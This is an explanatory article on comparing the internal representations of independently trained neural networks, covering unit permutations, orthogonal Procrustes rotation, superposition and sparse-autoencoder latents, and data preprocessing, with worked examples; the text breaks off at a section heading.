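# Aligning learned features across independently trained networks: Procrustes rotations, canonical correlation and optimal transport

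## What it means for two networks to share features

Feature alignment is the search for a correspondence between the internal representations of two or more neural networks. A neural network is a chain of simple mathematical steps, called layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and tunes them on data. Two runs that differ only in this random start, called the seed, usually reach about the same accuracy with quite different weights. Researchers need a way to compare the networks' internal representations to tell whether both runs learned the same things, or to apply findings about one network to another.

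### Activations, units and features

To compare networks, researchers run a fixed list of inputs through each one and record the outputs of a chosen layer in a table called an activation matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines this matrix with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each of D neurons. A row holds the layer's response to one input, and a column, or unit, holds one neuron's responses to every input. For example, an activation matrix X with four inputs and two units might have the rows (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its first unit separates input 1 from input 2 and is zero on the others. Its second unit separates input 3 from input 4, half as strongly, and is zero on the others.

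A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the topic of a sentence. The term is hard to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network reliably devotes a neuron. They tentatively preferred the third, but it assumes that features recur across networks, which is what an alignment is meant to check.

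Elhage and colleagues also assumed that features correspond to directions. If feature i has direction w<sub>i</sub> and is present with strength s<sub>i</sub>, the activation vector is the sum of s<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> over all features. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. A feature's direction need not lie along a single unit's axis.

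A layer can hold more features than it has neurons, so its neurons often carry mixtures of features. This is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. If the colours' directions are 120 degrees apart and only red is present, at strength 1, a readout along the green direction gives −0.5. A later step can remove this false signal by setting negative numbers to zero. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap, so some interference remains, but it does little harm because rare features are seldom present together.

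To undo the mixing, researchers train a second model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. In the form that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used, it computes

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here x is an activation vector, e<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are learned encoder weights and an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry i of this dictionary is a latent, with an activation f<sub>i</sub>(x) on every input and a decoder direction d<sub>i</sub>. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x, while a penalty keeps most of the f<sub>i</sub> at zero. Wang and colleagues gave their SAEs 24,576 latents for activation vectors of 768 numbers. Latent activations can form the columns of a new, wider activation matrix, so methods for matching neurons can also match latents.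 A latent is only an estimate of a feature, because the dictionary also depends on how the SAE was trained.

Researchers disagree about how much neurons mix features. Anthropic (2023) judged the neuron a poor unit for human understanding, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a standard tool. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata roughly estimated that 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in one language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once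 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

This dispute affects how much we can expect from matching neurons one by one. A neuron in one network may well have a recognisable counterpart in another if most neurons carry one feature, but if neurons carry arbitrary mixtures of features, two networks could share every feature without having any matching neurons.

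### Why column 7 need not match column 7

A neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary, even if the neuron is perfectly interpretable. Swapping units 7 and 12 in one layer of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of D units has D! such orderings, and the random seed determines which one training reaches.

Some layers allow far more freedom than that. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a network of two linear layers that computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. Rotate the middle activations by any rotation matrix O, so that they become OW₁x, and let the next layer use W₂O⁻¹ in place of W₂. The two changes cancel:

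$$W_2O^{-1}\,O\,W_1x = W_2W_1x .$$

The function is identical, but column 7 now holds a blend of all the old columns.

In practical networks, the non-linear steps between linear ones limit how features can be transformed without changing the network's output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) works out these limits for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its MLP layers apply a non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, and when that function is the common GELU, the units can only be reordered. The residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output, can be rotated in any way once the normalisation step is in a form that depends only on a vector's length. Inside an attention head, where the model compares positions in a text, pairs of weight matrices act only through their product,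 so any invertible linear map applied to one can be cancelled by applying its inverse to the other. Theus and colleagues used these transformations to align independently trained GPT-2 models, and could then blend the weights of two models in any proportion with little or no rise in error.

Column 7 of an MLP layer is a neuron in an arbitrary position, whereas column 7 of a residual stream may be an arbitrary mixture of features. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that small transformers trained from different seeds hold the same content in residual streams that differ by what looks like a random rotation.

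A privileged basis is a coordinate system whose individual axes carry meaning. Elhage and colleagues argue that applying a function to each unit separately privileges the axes and encourages features to align with them, though superposition can still push features off the axes. Brown and colleagues tested whether the axes matter in an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated a layer at random, froze it, retrained everything after it, and repeated this layer by layer. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as it did with untrained random layers in the same positions.

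In practice, the residual stream partly has a privileged basis, though in theory it should have none. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the step for each weight separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why the separate scaling matters. If you rotate the weights before training and rotate them back afterwards, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotations, but Adam gives a different one.

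Two networks can each have a privileged basis without sharing it. Brown and colleagues paired the units of image networks from different seeds as closely as they could and found that the correlation between partners hardly improved as the networks grew wider. At most widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found that the responses of single units recur across networks more than chance would predict, even in deep layers. These findings are compatible because a match can be better than chance and still be poor.

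### What an alignment may change

Every alignment method fixes in advance which differences between two networks it will ignore. Three altered copies of X show what is at stake.

| Input | X | Units swapped | Space rotated by 45° | Second unit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1.41, −1.41) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 3) |
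| 4 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −3) |

The maps that a method allows, which range from strict to loose, determine which of these copies count as having the same features as X.

| Allowed map | What it leaves unchanged | Copies that count as the same as X |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | each unit's list of responses, and all distances and angles between inputs | swapped |
| Rotation or reflection | all distances and angles between inputs | swapped, rotated |
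| Any invertible linear map | what a linear readout can recover | swapped, rotated, tripled |

Each row includes the one above it. A reordering is a special case of a rotation or reflection, which is itself an invertible linear map. Most methods also ignore a shift of all the points together and a rescaling of the whole matrix by a single factor.

Allowing only reordering makes sense if features are taken to be individual units. In the rotated copy, both units respond to all four inputs, and neither responds as the first unit of X did. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating a rotated version as equivalent would ignore the meaning of those axes.

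Someone who thinks of features as directions can accept the rotated copy, because its four points form the same shape. The tripled copy is harder to judge. It loses no information, since the next layer can divide the second unit by three, and Raghu and colleagues (2017) used this argument to treat all invertible linear maps as harmless. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues opposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They observed that networks from different seeds tend to agree on which contrasts are large, so a method that ignores size discards something the networks share. In X, inputs 1 and 2 are furthest apart, at a distance of 4, but in the tripled copy inputs 3 and 4 are, at a distance of 6. Gradient descent is also sensitive to such stretching, though not to rotation.

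They also proved that a measure that ignores invertible linear maps cannot tell two networks apart once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because such a map can then generally turn any activation matrix into any other. There is also no convenient middle option between ignoring only rotations and ignoring all invertible linear maps. Any invertible linear map breaks down into a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation, so a measure that ignores both rotations and unequal stretches ignores all of them.

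Kornblith and colleagues treat representations as equivalent if they differ only by a rotation and a common scale. This is a sensible default for a residual stream, but less so for MLP neurons, where reordering is the only change that preserves the network's function. Their argument about training also assumes plain gradient descent, which is invariant to rotation, unlike Adam.

Reordering works only when both networks have the same number of units. Khosla and Williams removed this restriction with soft matching, which can split a unit among several partners. Each network has a total mass of 1, spread evenly over its units. If one network has two units and the other has three, the units in the first hold 1/2 each and those in the second must receive 1/3 each. In one solution, each of the two units sends 1/3 to a separate partner, filling it, and the remaining 1/6 to the third. When the networks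 have equal numbers of units, the best plan is an ordinary one-to-one matching. Soft matching therefore relaxes reordering but is not a rotation, because it cannot subtract one unit from another, which the 45-degree rotation does.

### Where the methods came from

All three families of method are older than the present interest in comparing networks. DuPre and Poline (2019), in *An overview of functional alignment in artificial and biological neural networks*, trace canonical correlation analysis to the statistician Harold Hotelling, who in 1936 looked for the combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most. Procrustes rotation is named after the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit the bed. It was developed in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying factors. Factors are determined only up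 to a rotation, so psychologists who wanted to compare two studies first had to rotate one set of factors to match the other. Peter Schönemann published a general solution to this problem in 1966, and John Gower extended the method to several data sets in 1975.

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans: two people who watch the same film do not show matching activity at matching points of the cortex. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues used Gower's method to bring such recordings into a common space, and called this hyperalignment. In 2017 Samuel Smith and colleagues rotated the word embeddings of one language onto those of another.

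In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether deep networks learn the same units. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random seeds, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and correlated the units of one network with those of another over a large set of images. Some pairs were almost perfectly correlated, but 17% of units in the first layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

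A unit with no one-to-one match in the other network could still respond to a feature that both networks had learned. Li and colleagues also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, and an average of 4.7 units sufficed in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They suggested that one network might spread its response to faces over six units and another over five, which would leave the sixth unit without a match even though both networks respond to faces. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the particular axes within them. The evidence is weaker for the three deeper layers, where even an unrestricted weighted sum predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had failed.

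## Choosing and preparing what is compared

Before fitting a map, researchers make several choices that affect how similar two networks look. They choose the inputs and which layers and positions to record, then make the two activation matrices comparable. They also decide whether the columns are neurons or SAE latents, which can turn a poor match into a good one.

### Matching the rows

Corresponding rows of the two matrices must hold the networks' responses to the same input, because nothing else links the matrices at the start. The choice of inputs also limits which features can be aligned. If every text is a news article, units that respond only to Python code will be inactive in both networks, so they can't be matched.

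Too few inputs make networks look more alike than they are. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable angles, so it can fit many chance patterns in a small sample. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, measured the distance remaining between layers of two image networks after the best rotation. That distance was still growing when they used all 10,000 images in their test set. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same number of inputs.

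When two networks have the same architecture, the obvious choice is to pair layers at the same position. When their depths differ, one can compare every layer of one with every layer of the other. Reporting only the best pair would overstate the similarity, since the highest of many scores is partly due to chance.

The exact point where activations are recorded also matters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use "neuron" for a hidden unit of a transformer's MLP layer and read its activation after the non-linear step. Each neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The MLP layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors, so each coordinate of that output mixes contributions from many neurons. Some studies also call these coordinates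 neurons, although they lack the privileged basis of the hidden layer.

Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and different models split it differently. If "unbelievable" is one token in one model and three in another, the rows no longer line up. Averaging the activations over a whole passage solves this and preserves broad features such as topic or language, but it shrinks a feature that is active on one token in 200 to a two-hundredth of its strength. To keep word-level features, one can record both models' activations at the last token of each word, the first point at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole word. Keeping only tokens with the same boundaries in both models is stricter, but it tends to drop names, rare words and code.

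Image networks have a similar problem with positions. A convolutional layer applies the same filters across an image, and might have 512 filters on a 7-by-7 grid. Treating each filter at each position as a separate unit gives 25,088 columns, and a rotation can then mix positions freely. Williams and colleagues showed that such a comparison cannot distinguish a coherent image from one with its pixels shuffled. Their alternative applies the rotation only across filters and allows the whole grid to shift. The best shifts were usually close to zero, and the measure stabilized with fewer images. Recording one position and ignoring the rest takes less computation.

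### Splitting, centring and scaling

The next step is to set some inputs aside before computing anything from the data, even an average. A search for the best partner or rotation always fits some noise, and we can measure how much only on unseen inputs. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, repeated their comparisons over five splits of the data. For one measure, they chose each unit's partner on one part of the data and calculated the correlation on the other. Splitting text by document is safer than splitting it by token, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context. An SAE is also a fitted model, so its training data should exclude the test inputs.

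Centring subtracts each column's mean, calculated on the training part. Klabunde and colleagues point out that constant shifts then don't affect the comparison. Correlation-based methods always include this step. After centring, an SAE latent no longer has the value zero when it is inactive. For example, a latent that is active at strength 1 on 1% of inputs has the value −0.01 on all the others.

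Scaling can mean several operations, which preserve different properties. The length of a row, column or whole matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Operation | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract each column's mean | unchanged | changed |
| Divide the whole matrix by its length | all changed by the same factor | unchanged |
| Divide each row by its length | changed | unchanged |
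| Divide each column by its length | changed | changed |

Before fitting a rotation, researchers usually divide the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, because this removes only the overall scale. Dividing each row by its own norm helps when a few inputs with very large activations would otherwise dominate the fit, but it discards how strongly the network responded to each input.

Dividing each column by its length works well for matching individual units, but it can prevent a rotation from aligning two matrices exactly. In the example matrix X of the first section, inputs 1 and 2 are 4 apart and inputs 3 and 4 are 2 apart. Column scaling makes both distances 1.41. The rotated copy of X starts with the same distances as X, but its two columns have equal lengths, so scaling shrinks both distances by the same factor, to 1.79 and 0.89. Because the distances in the two scaled matrices differ,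 no rotation can turn one matrix exactly into the other.

When matching units, scaling the columns is well justified if the network uses ReLU. Doubling a ReLU neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so the size of the activation is arbitrary. Whitening also removes the correlations between columns. Williams and colleagues define a parameter, α, that adjusts the preprocessing gradually from centring alone (α = 1) to full whitening (α = 0), where the comparison ignores any difference that an invertible linear map can remove.

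### Networks of different widths

A rotation needs two matrices with the same number of columns. Zero-padding adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix without changing any distances or angles. The alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses a matrix along its directions of greatest variance and keeps only the top ones. If both networks keep as many directions as the narrower one has units, PCA discards only the wider network's lowest-variance directions. These may include rare features, since a feature present at strength 1 on half of the inputs has a variance of 0.25, while one present at the same strength on 1% of inputs has a variance of about 0.01.

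Neither step is necessary if the aim is only to measure the distance. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) rewrites the distance in terms of the covariances between units, both within each network and across the two. The covariances across networks can be computed even when the networks have different widths. Khosla and Williams use a similar formula.

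When the aim is to match units, padding creates blank partners and PCA replaces the units altogether. Soft matching needs neither step.

### How superposition lowers matching scores

None of these steps determines what the columns should be. Neurons are the simplest choice, but superposition lowers their matching scores. Longon and colleagues derived the size of this reduction for one-to-one matching.

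Suppose that two networks with D neurons each have learned the same F features, where F is larger than D. Let Z be a matrix of feature strengths, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each network mixes the features into neurons with its own table of weights:

$$Y_a = ZA_a,\qquad Y_b = ZA_b .$$

Column i of A<sub>a</sub> lists how much of each feature goes into neuron i of the first network. Assume that the features are whitened, so that ZᵀZ is the identity matrix, and that every neuron's column has mean zero and length 1. The table of correlations between the two sets of neurons is then

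$$Y_a^{\top}Y_b = A_a^{\top}Z^{\top}Z A_b = A_a^{\top}A_b .$$

The correlation between two neurons now depends only on how much their lists of weights overlap, not on Z. The average correlation over the best pairing reaches 1 only if both networks use the same lists, possibly in a different order.

A neuron in the first network may carry a single feature, while one in the second carries the same feature mixed equally with two others. The second neuron's three weights must each be 1/√3 for its weight vector to have length 1, so its correlation with the first neuron is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If a neuron mixes n features equally, its correlation with any single-feature neuron is at most 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten.

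Scores also fall when neurons in both networks mix features, even if every neuron mixes the same small number. If neurons in one network pair features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and neurons in the other pair them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best-matched neurons share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

A rotation would solve the problem if the two mixing tables differed only by a rotation. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, examined what happens when they do not. They studied linear regression and two measures that ignore rotations, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA). RSA and CKA compare the networks' tables of similarity between inputs. In the notation above, such a table is

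$$YY^{\top} = ZAA^{\top}Z^{\top},$$

so it depends on AAᵀ, which records how much each pair of features overlaps in the network. With fewer neurons than features, these overlaps cannot all be zero. Two networks that let different pairs of features overlap will disagree about which inputs are similar.

Liu and colleagues then calculated that two networks that mix the same features at random and independently have an expected score of roughly D/(D + F), where D is the number of neurons and F is the number of features. This approaches D/F when there are far fewer neurons than features. Regression gives a similar score because each neuron in the second network is a random direction in a space of F features, and the D neurons of the first network cover only D of those dimensions. On average, they can predict a D/F share of that neuron's variance. No linear map can do better, so replacing a rotation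 with CCA would not recover the shared features.

The features may still be recoverable by a non-linear method. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, implies that about k ln(F/k) neurons are enough if at most k of the F features are present at once, up to a constant factor that is not known exactly. For 1,000 features with eight present at a time, the formula gives about 39 neurons. The expected similarity score at that width is only 0.04, and it rises to only 0.16 with five times as many neurons. Simulations with 1,000 features and 200 random pairs of mixing tables per setting closely matched the predicted curves.

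This can put pairs of networks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 1,000 features each, of which they shared between 70% and 100%, and varied the number of neurons in one network. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the latter had fewer neurons. If 50 features are present at a time, for example, the random-mixing calculation gives about 0.20 for a pair with identical features and widths of 450 and 150, but about 0.25 for a pair that shares 80% of its features and has 450 neurons in each network.

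The predicted size of the effect depends on assuming that each network mixes features independently of the others. Networks with the same architecture and training data may learn similar mixtures, and some prominent features may reliably have dedicated neurons, like the face-selective cells in primate brains. Real features also tend to occur together, whereas the derivations assume they are uncorrelated. The formulas are therefore more useful as evidence that low scores can mislead than as a way to correct those scores.

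### What changes when latents replace neurons

If mixing is the problem, matching should improve once an SAE has separated the features. Longon and colleagues first tested this on small networks, using generated data with 64 known features, each present 10% of the time. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds to compress the features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and reconstruct them. The two networks in a pair did mix shared features differently. Almost every neuron's weights on those features correlated below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network.

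They then trained an SAE with 64 latents on each network and calculated soft-matching scores on the 20% of the data held out from SAE training. Replacing neurons with latents raised the score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. At 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features, the score approached the ideal of 1.

The score fell at 8 neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two small networks had kept different features, in which case a low score is correct. The SAEs may also have separated the features less well, since their latents' advantage over neurons in matching the true features was smaller in the smaller networks.

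Wider, sparser matrices might match better for reasons unrelated to the features. To control for this, Longon and colleagues replaced one of the two SAEs with an untrained SAE of the same shape. This control belongs in any such comparison, along with the other null tests described in a later section.

Longon and colleagues repeated the experiment on two kinds of image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each kind, they trained two networks from different seeds and compared them on 50,000 images. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, latents matched worse than the original units at an intermediate layer and better at a deep one. In ViT-B/16, a transformer, latents matched better at both depths, more so at the deeper one. The researchers argue that deeper layers hold more complex and rarer features, which favours superposition. They suggest that the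 earlier ResNet layer may have little mixing to undo, in which case the SAE's errors worsen the match more than unmixing improves it.

In regression, latents from one network usually predicted the other network's original units better than the first network's own units did. But predicting latents from latents was worse than predicting units from units in every case except the toy network with 32 neurons. This is likely because a linear map can already remix separated features, so a second SAE mainly adds more error. One-to-one matching therefore needs latents from both networks, while a linear map usually works better when only the source is converted. Converting only the source also improved predictions of human brain responses to pictures, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16 in one person, with similar patterns in three others.

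Liu and colleagues tried the linear version on pretrained networks. They compared 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of image model. They trained SAEs on 40,000 images and tested on another 10,000. In most cases, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

This result is weaker evidence for superposition than it first appears. Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs together, and each model's latents had to reconstruct the other model's activations as well as its own. The latents that predicted the second model better had therefore already been trained on its activations. There were also twice as many latents as raw units, and the study reports no control with untrained SAEs. The gain on unseen images suggests that the models share a sparse code, but a flexible non-linear map could produce some of that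 gain without superposition.

Longon and colleagues' experiments with artificial data are easier to interpret because the true features are known. SAEs trained separately on two networks, without access to those features, recovered much of the lost similarity when there were enough neurons to make recovery possible. In real networks the true features are unknown, and Longon and colleagues accept that an SAE might construct new representations instead of separating old ones. SAEs trained from different seeds can also learn different latents from the same activations, so a poor match between latents does not necessarily mean that the networks differ.

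### The case for matching neurons directly

The case for latents is weaker if most neurons already carry one feature. Cammarata estimated that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence for superposition, with later improvements in architecture. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the improved version.

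Tigges and colleagues examined a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, except in one always-active part of the model, prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but some had several unrelated roles. Descriptions written by AI agents could be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text.

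Neither this work nor the superposition formulas show how well neurons match across networks. The formulas describe what would happen if neurons were mixtures, and the new studies mostly examine one network at a time. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons between a model and its fine-tuned versions, but those models share a starting point, so neuron 7 is the same neuron in each. Even if every neuron in two independently trained networks had a clear meaning, the two sets of meanings might not match.

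The experiments with latents do not rule out the more favourable view of neurons. Liu and colleagues recorded the residual stream and MLP outputs, and Longon and colleagues also used MLP outputs for their transformer, but neither recorded the hidden units that Tigges and colleagues call neurons. The gains from SAEs in those transformers therefore do not show that hidden neurons match badly. The ResNet50 result is more relevant because that network's units feed directly into a ReLU, and there the SAE helped only at the deeper layer.

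Neurons with a clear meaning can still produce low correlations. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks cover broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which separate into specific neurons in larger networks. If the broad neuron responds equally to four kinds of car that never appear together and are all rare, its correlation with each specific neuron is about 0.5, the same as for a neuron that mixes four unrelated features. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking what the candidate partners respond to.

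Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once has a similar limit, because it concerns single moments, while a correlation covers the whole data set. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same each time, but its activations would correlate imperfectly with those of a neuron in another network that responds only to the Gospels. Comparing what neurons contribute could reveal a match that comparing their activations would miss, but it would require the two networks' output vocabularies to correspond.

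Because positive and negative activations play separate roles, it may help to split each neuron's column into two, one for each sign. Suppose a neuron's positive activations mark feature p and its negative ones mark q, while a neuron in the other network combines p with r. If the three features are equally variable and uncorrelated, the whole columns correlate at only 0.5, but after splitting, the two halves that carry p can match almost perfectly. Setting weak activations to zero might also help, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence through their strongest 3% of activations in each direction.

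Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, need extra care. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the models sort tokens between experts. Grouping the same tokens by a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. If two models sort tokens differently, a neuron from one and a neuron from the other will also be active together on few inputs, so their correlation depends on far fewer inputs than there are rows in the data.

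For MLP layers, it makes sense to match the hidden neurons first, because this requires no second model and introduces no reconstruction error. If sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents then match much better than the neurons on unseen inputs, and better than latents from untrained SAEs, a plausible explanation is that individual neurons mix several features. There is less reason to start with individual coordinates in the residual stream, where features may be rotated.

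## Fitting a rotation: orthogonal Procrustes

If two residual streams hold the same features in rotated directions, a single rotation should align their activation matrices. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two networks' activations on the same inputs. It has an exact solution, and the resulting matrix can also transfer a probe or an SAE from one network to the other.

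### The best rotation and its score

Let X and Y be centred activation matrices with N matched rows and D columns each. The problem is to find

$$\min_{Q}\ \|Y-XQ\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\top}Q=I .$$

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, or length, of a matrix. The condition QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, restricts Q to rotations and reflections. Expanding the square gives

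$$\|Y-XQ\|^2=\|Y\|^2+\|XQ\|^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\top}X^{\top}Y),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation leaves lengths alone, so ‖XQ‖ = ‖X‖ and only the last term depends on Q. The best Q is therefore the one that makes tr(QᵀXᵀY) largest.

The matrix XᵀY records how strongly each unit of the first network varies together with each unit of the second. Its singular value decomposition is XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on that are never negative. Matrices can move cyclically inside a trace, so

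$$\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\top}U\Sigma V^{\top})=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,V^{\top}Q^{\top}U)=\sum_i \sigma_i z_{ii},\qquad Z=V^{\top}Q^{\top}U .$$

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every z<sub>ii</sub> equals 1, which makes Z the identity and gives

$$Q=UV^{\top}.$$

Q maps each column of U, a direction in the first network, to the matching column of V, a direction in the second. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) uses this solution to align BERT models trained separately on different languages, with a bilingual dictionary to pair the rows. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to face-recognition networks.

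Dividing the largest possible trace by the two matrices' lengths gives a similarity score:

$$s=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}.$$

The similarity s runs from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 only if one matrix is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Some studies, including *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), fit a single scale factor along with the rotation, and together these explain a fraction s² of the variance in Y.

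The four-input matrix X from the first section has a squared length of 10, and its three altered copies score as follows.

| Copy of X | Rows of XᵀY | Singular values | Best Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | (0, 8), (2, 0) | 8 and 2 | swap the units | 10/10 = 1 |
| Space rotated by 45° | (5.66, 5.66), (−1.41, 1.41) | 8 and 2 | rotate by 45° | 10/10 = 1 |
| Second unit tripled | (8, 0), (0, 6) | 8 and 6 | change nothing | 14/√260 ≈ 0.87 |

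No rotation improves the tripled copy, because its points already lie along the right axes but at the wrong distances. Even with a free scale factor, a quarter of its variance remains unexplained. Allowing reflections helps with the swapped copy, because swapping two axes is a reflection, and the best pure rotation would score only (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Computing XᵀY takes about ND² multiplications, and the decomposition adds a multiple of D³. With 65,536 tokens and 512 dimensions, XᵀY takes about 17 billion multiplications, which a graphics card does in seconds. XᵀY can be summed batch by batch, so the activations never have to be in memory all at once.

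For networks of unequal width, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses a rectangular Q with orthonormal rows. When the narrower network is the source, the same formula gives the solution, and the result is the same as if the narrower matrix were padded with columns of zeros.

### Moving probes, steering vectors and SAEs

Once Q is known, an activation x in the first network has an estimated counterpart y in the second:

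$$y\approx(x-\mu_X)Q+\mu_Y ,$$

where μ<sub>X</sub> and μ<sub>Y</sub> are the two networks' mean activations. The same matrix translates tools built on the first network. A probe is a linear readout trained to detect some property, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour.

| In the first network | In the second network |
|---|---|
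| Steering vector v | vQ |
| Probe w·(x − μ<sub>X</sub>) + b | (wQ)·(y − μ<sub>Y</sub>) + b |
| SAE encoder and decoder directions e<sub>i</sub> and d<sub>i</sub>, on centred activations | e<sub>i</sub>Q and d<sub>i</sub>Q, with the same offsets |

In the example, the probe (1, 0) gives 2 on input 1. For the rotated copy, the probe becomes (0.71, 0.71), which also gives 2 on that copy's first row, (1.41, 1.41).

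Probes and steering vectors transform in the same way only because Q is orthogonal. Under a general invertible map M, a steering vector v becomes vM, but a probe must be transformed by the inverse transpose of M to give the same readings. If M shrinks a direction almost to zero, its inverse magnifies noise in that direction, which can't happen with a rotation.

An SAE is more sensitive than a probe to shifts and changes of scale, since each latent turns on only above a threshold. A latent with an offset of −1 fires when e·x exceeds 1. If the second network's activations are all twice as large, that latent will fire on many inputs where it should stay at zero. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) fitted one orthogonal map between separately trained image-and-text models and found that centring mainly improved the angle between paired vectors and made almost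 no difference to retrieving the right class. Leaving out centring would probably matter more for SAE latents.

You can also rotate first, before training a single SAE on the pooled activations of both networks. Each latent then has one direction for both networks, so there are no dictionaries to match. If the rotation fits badly, though, the SAE may learn separate latents for each network.

### What a rotation cannot repair

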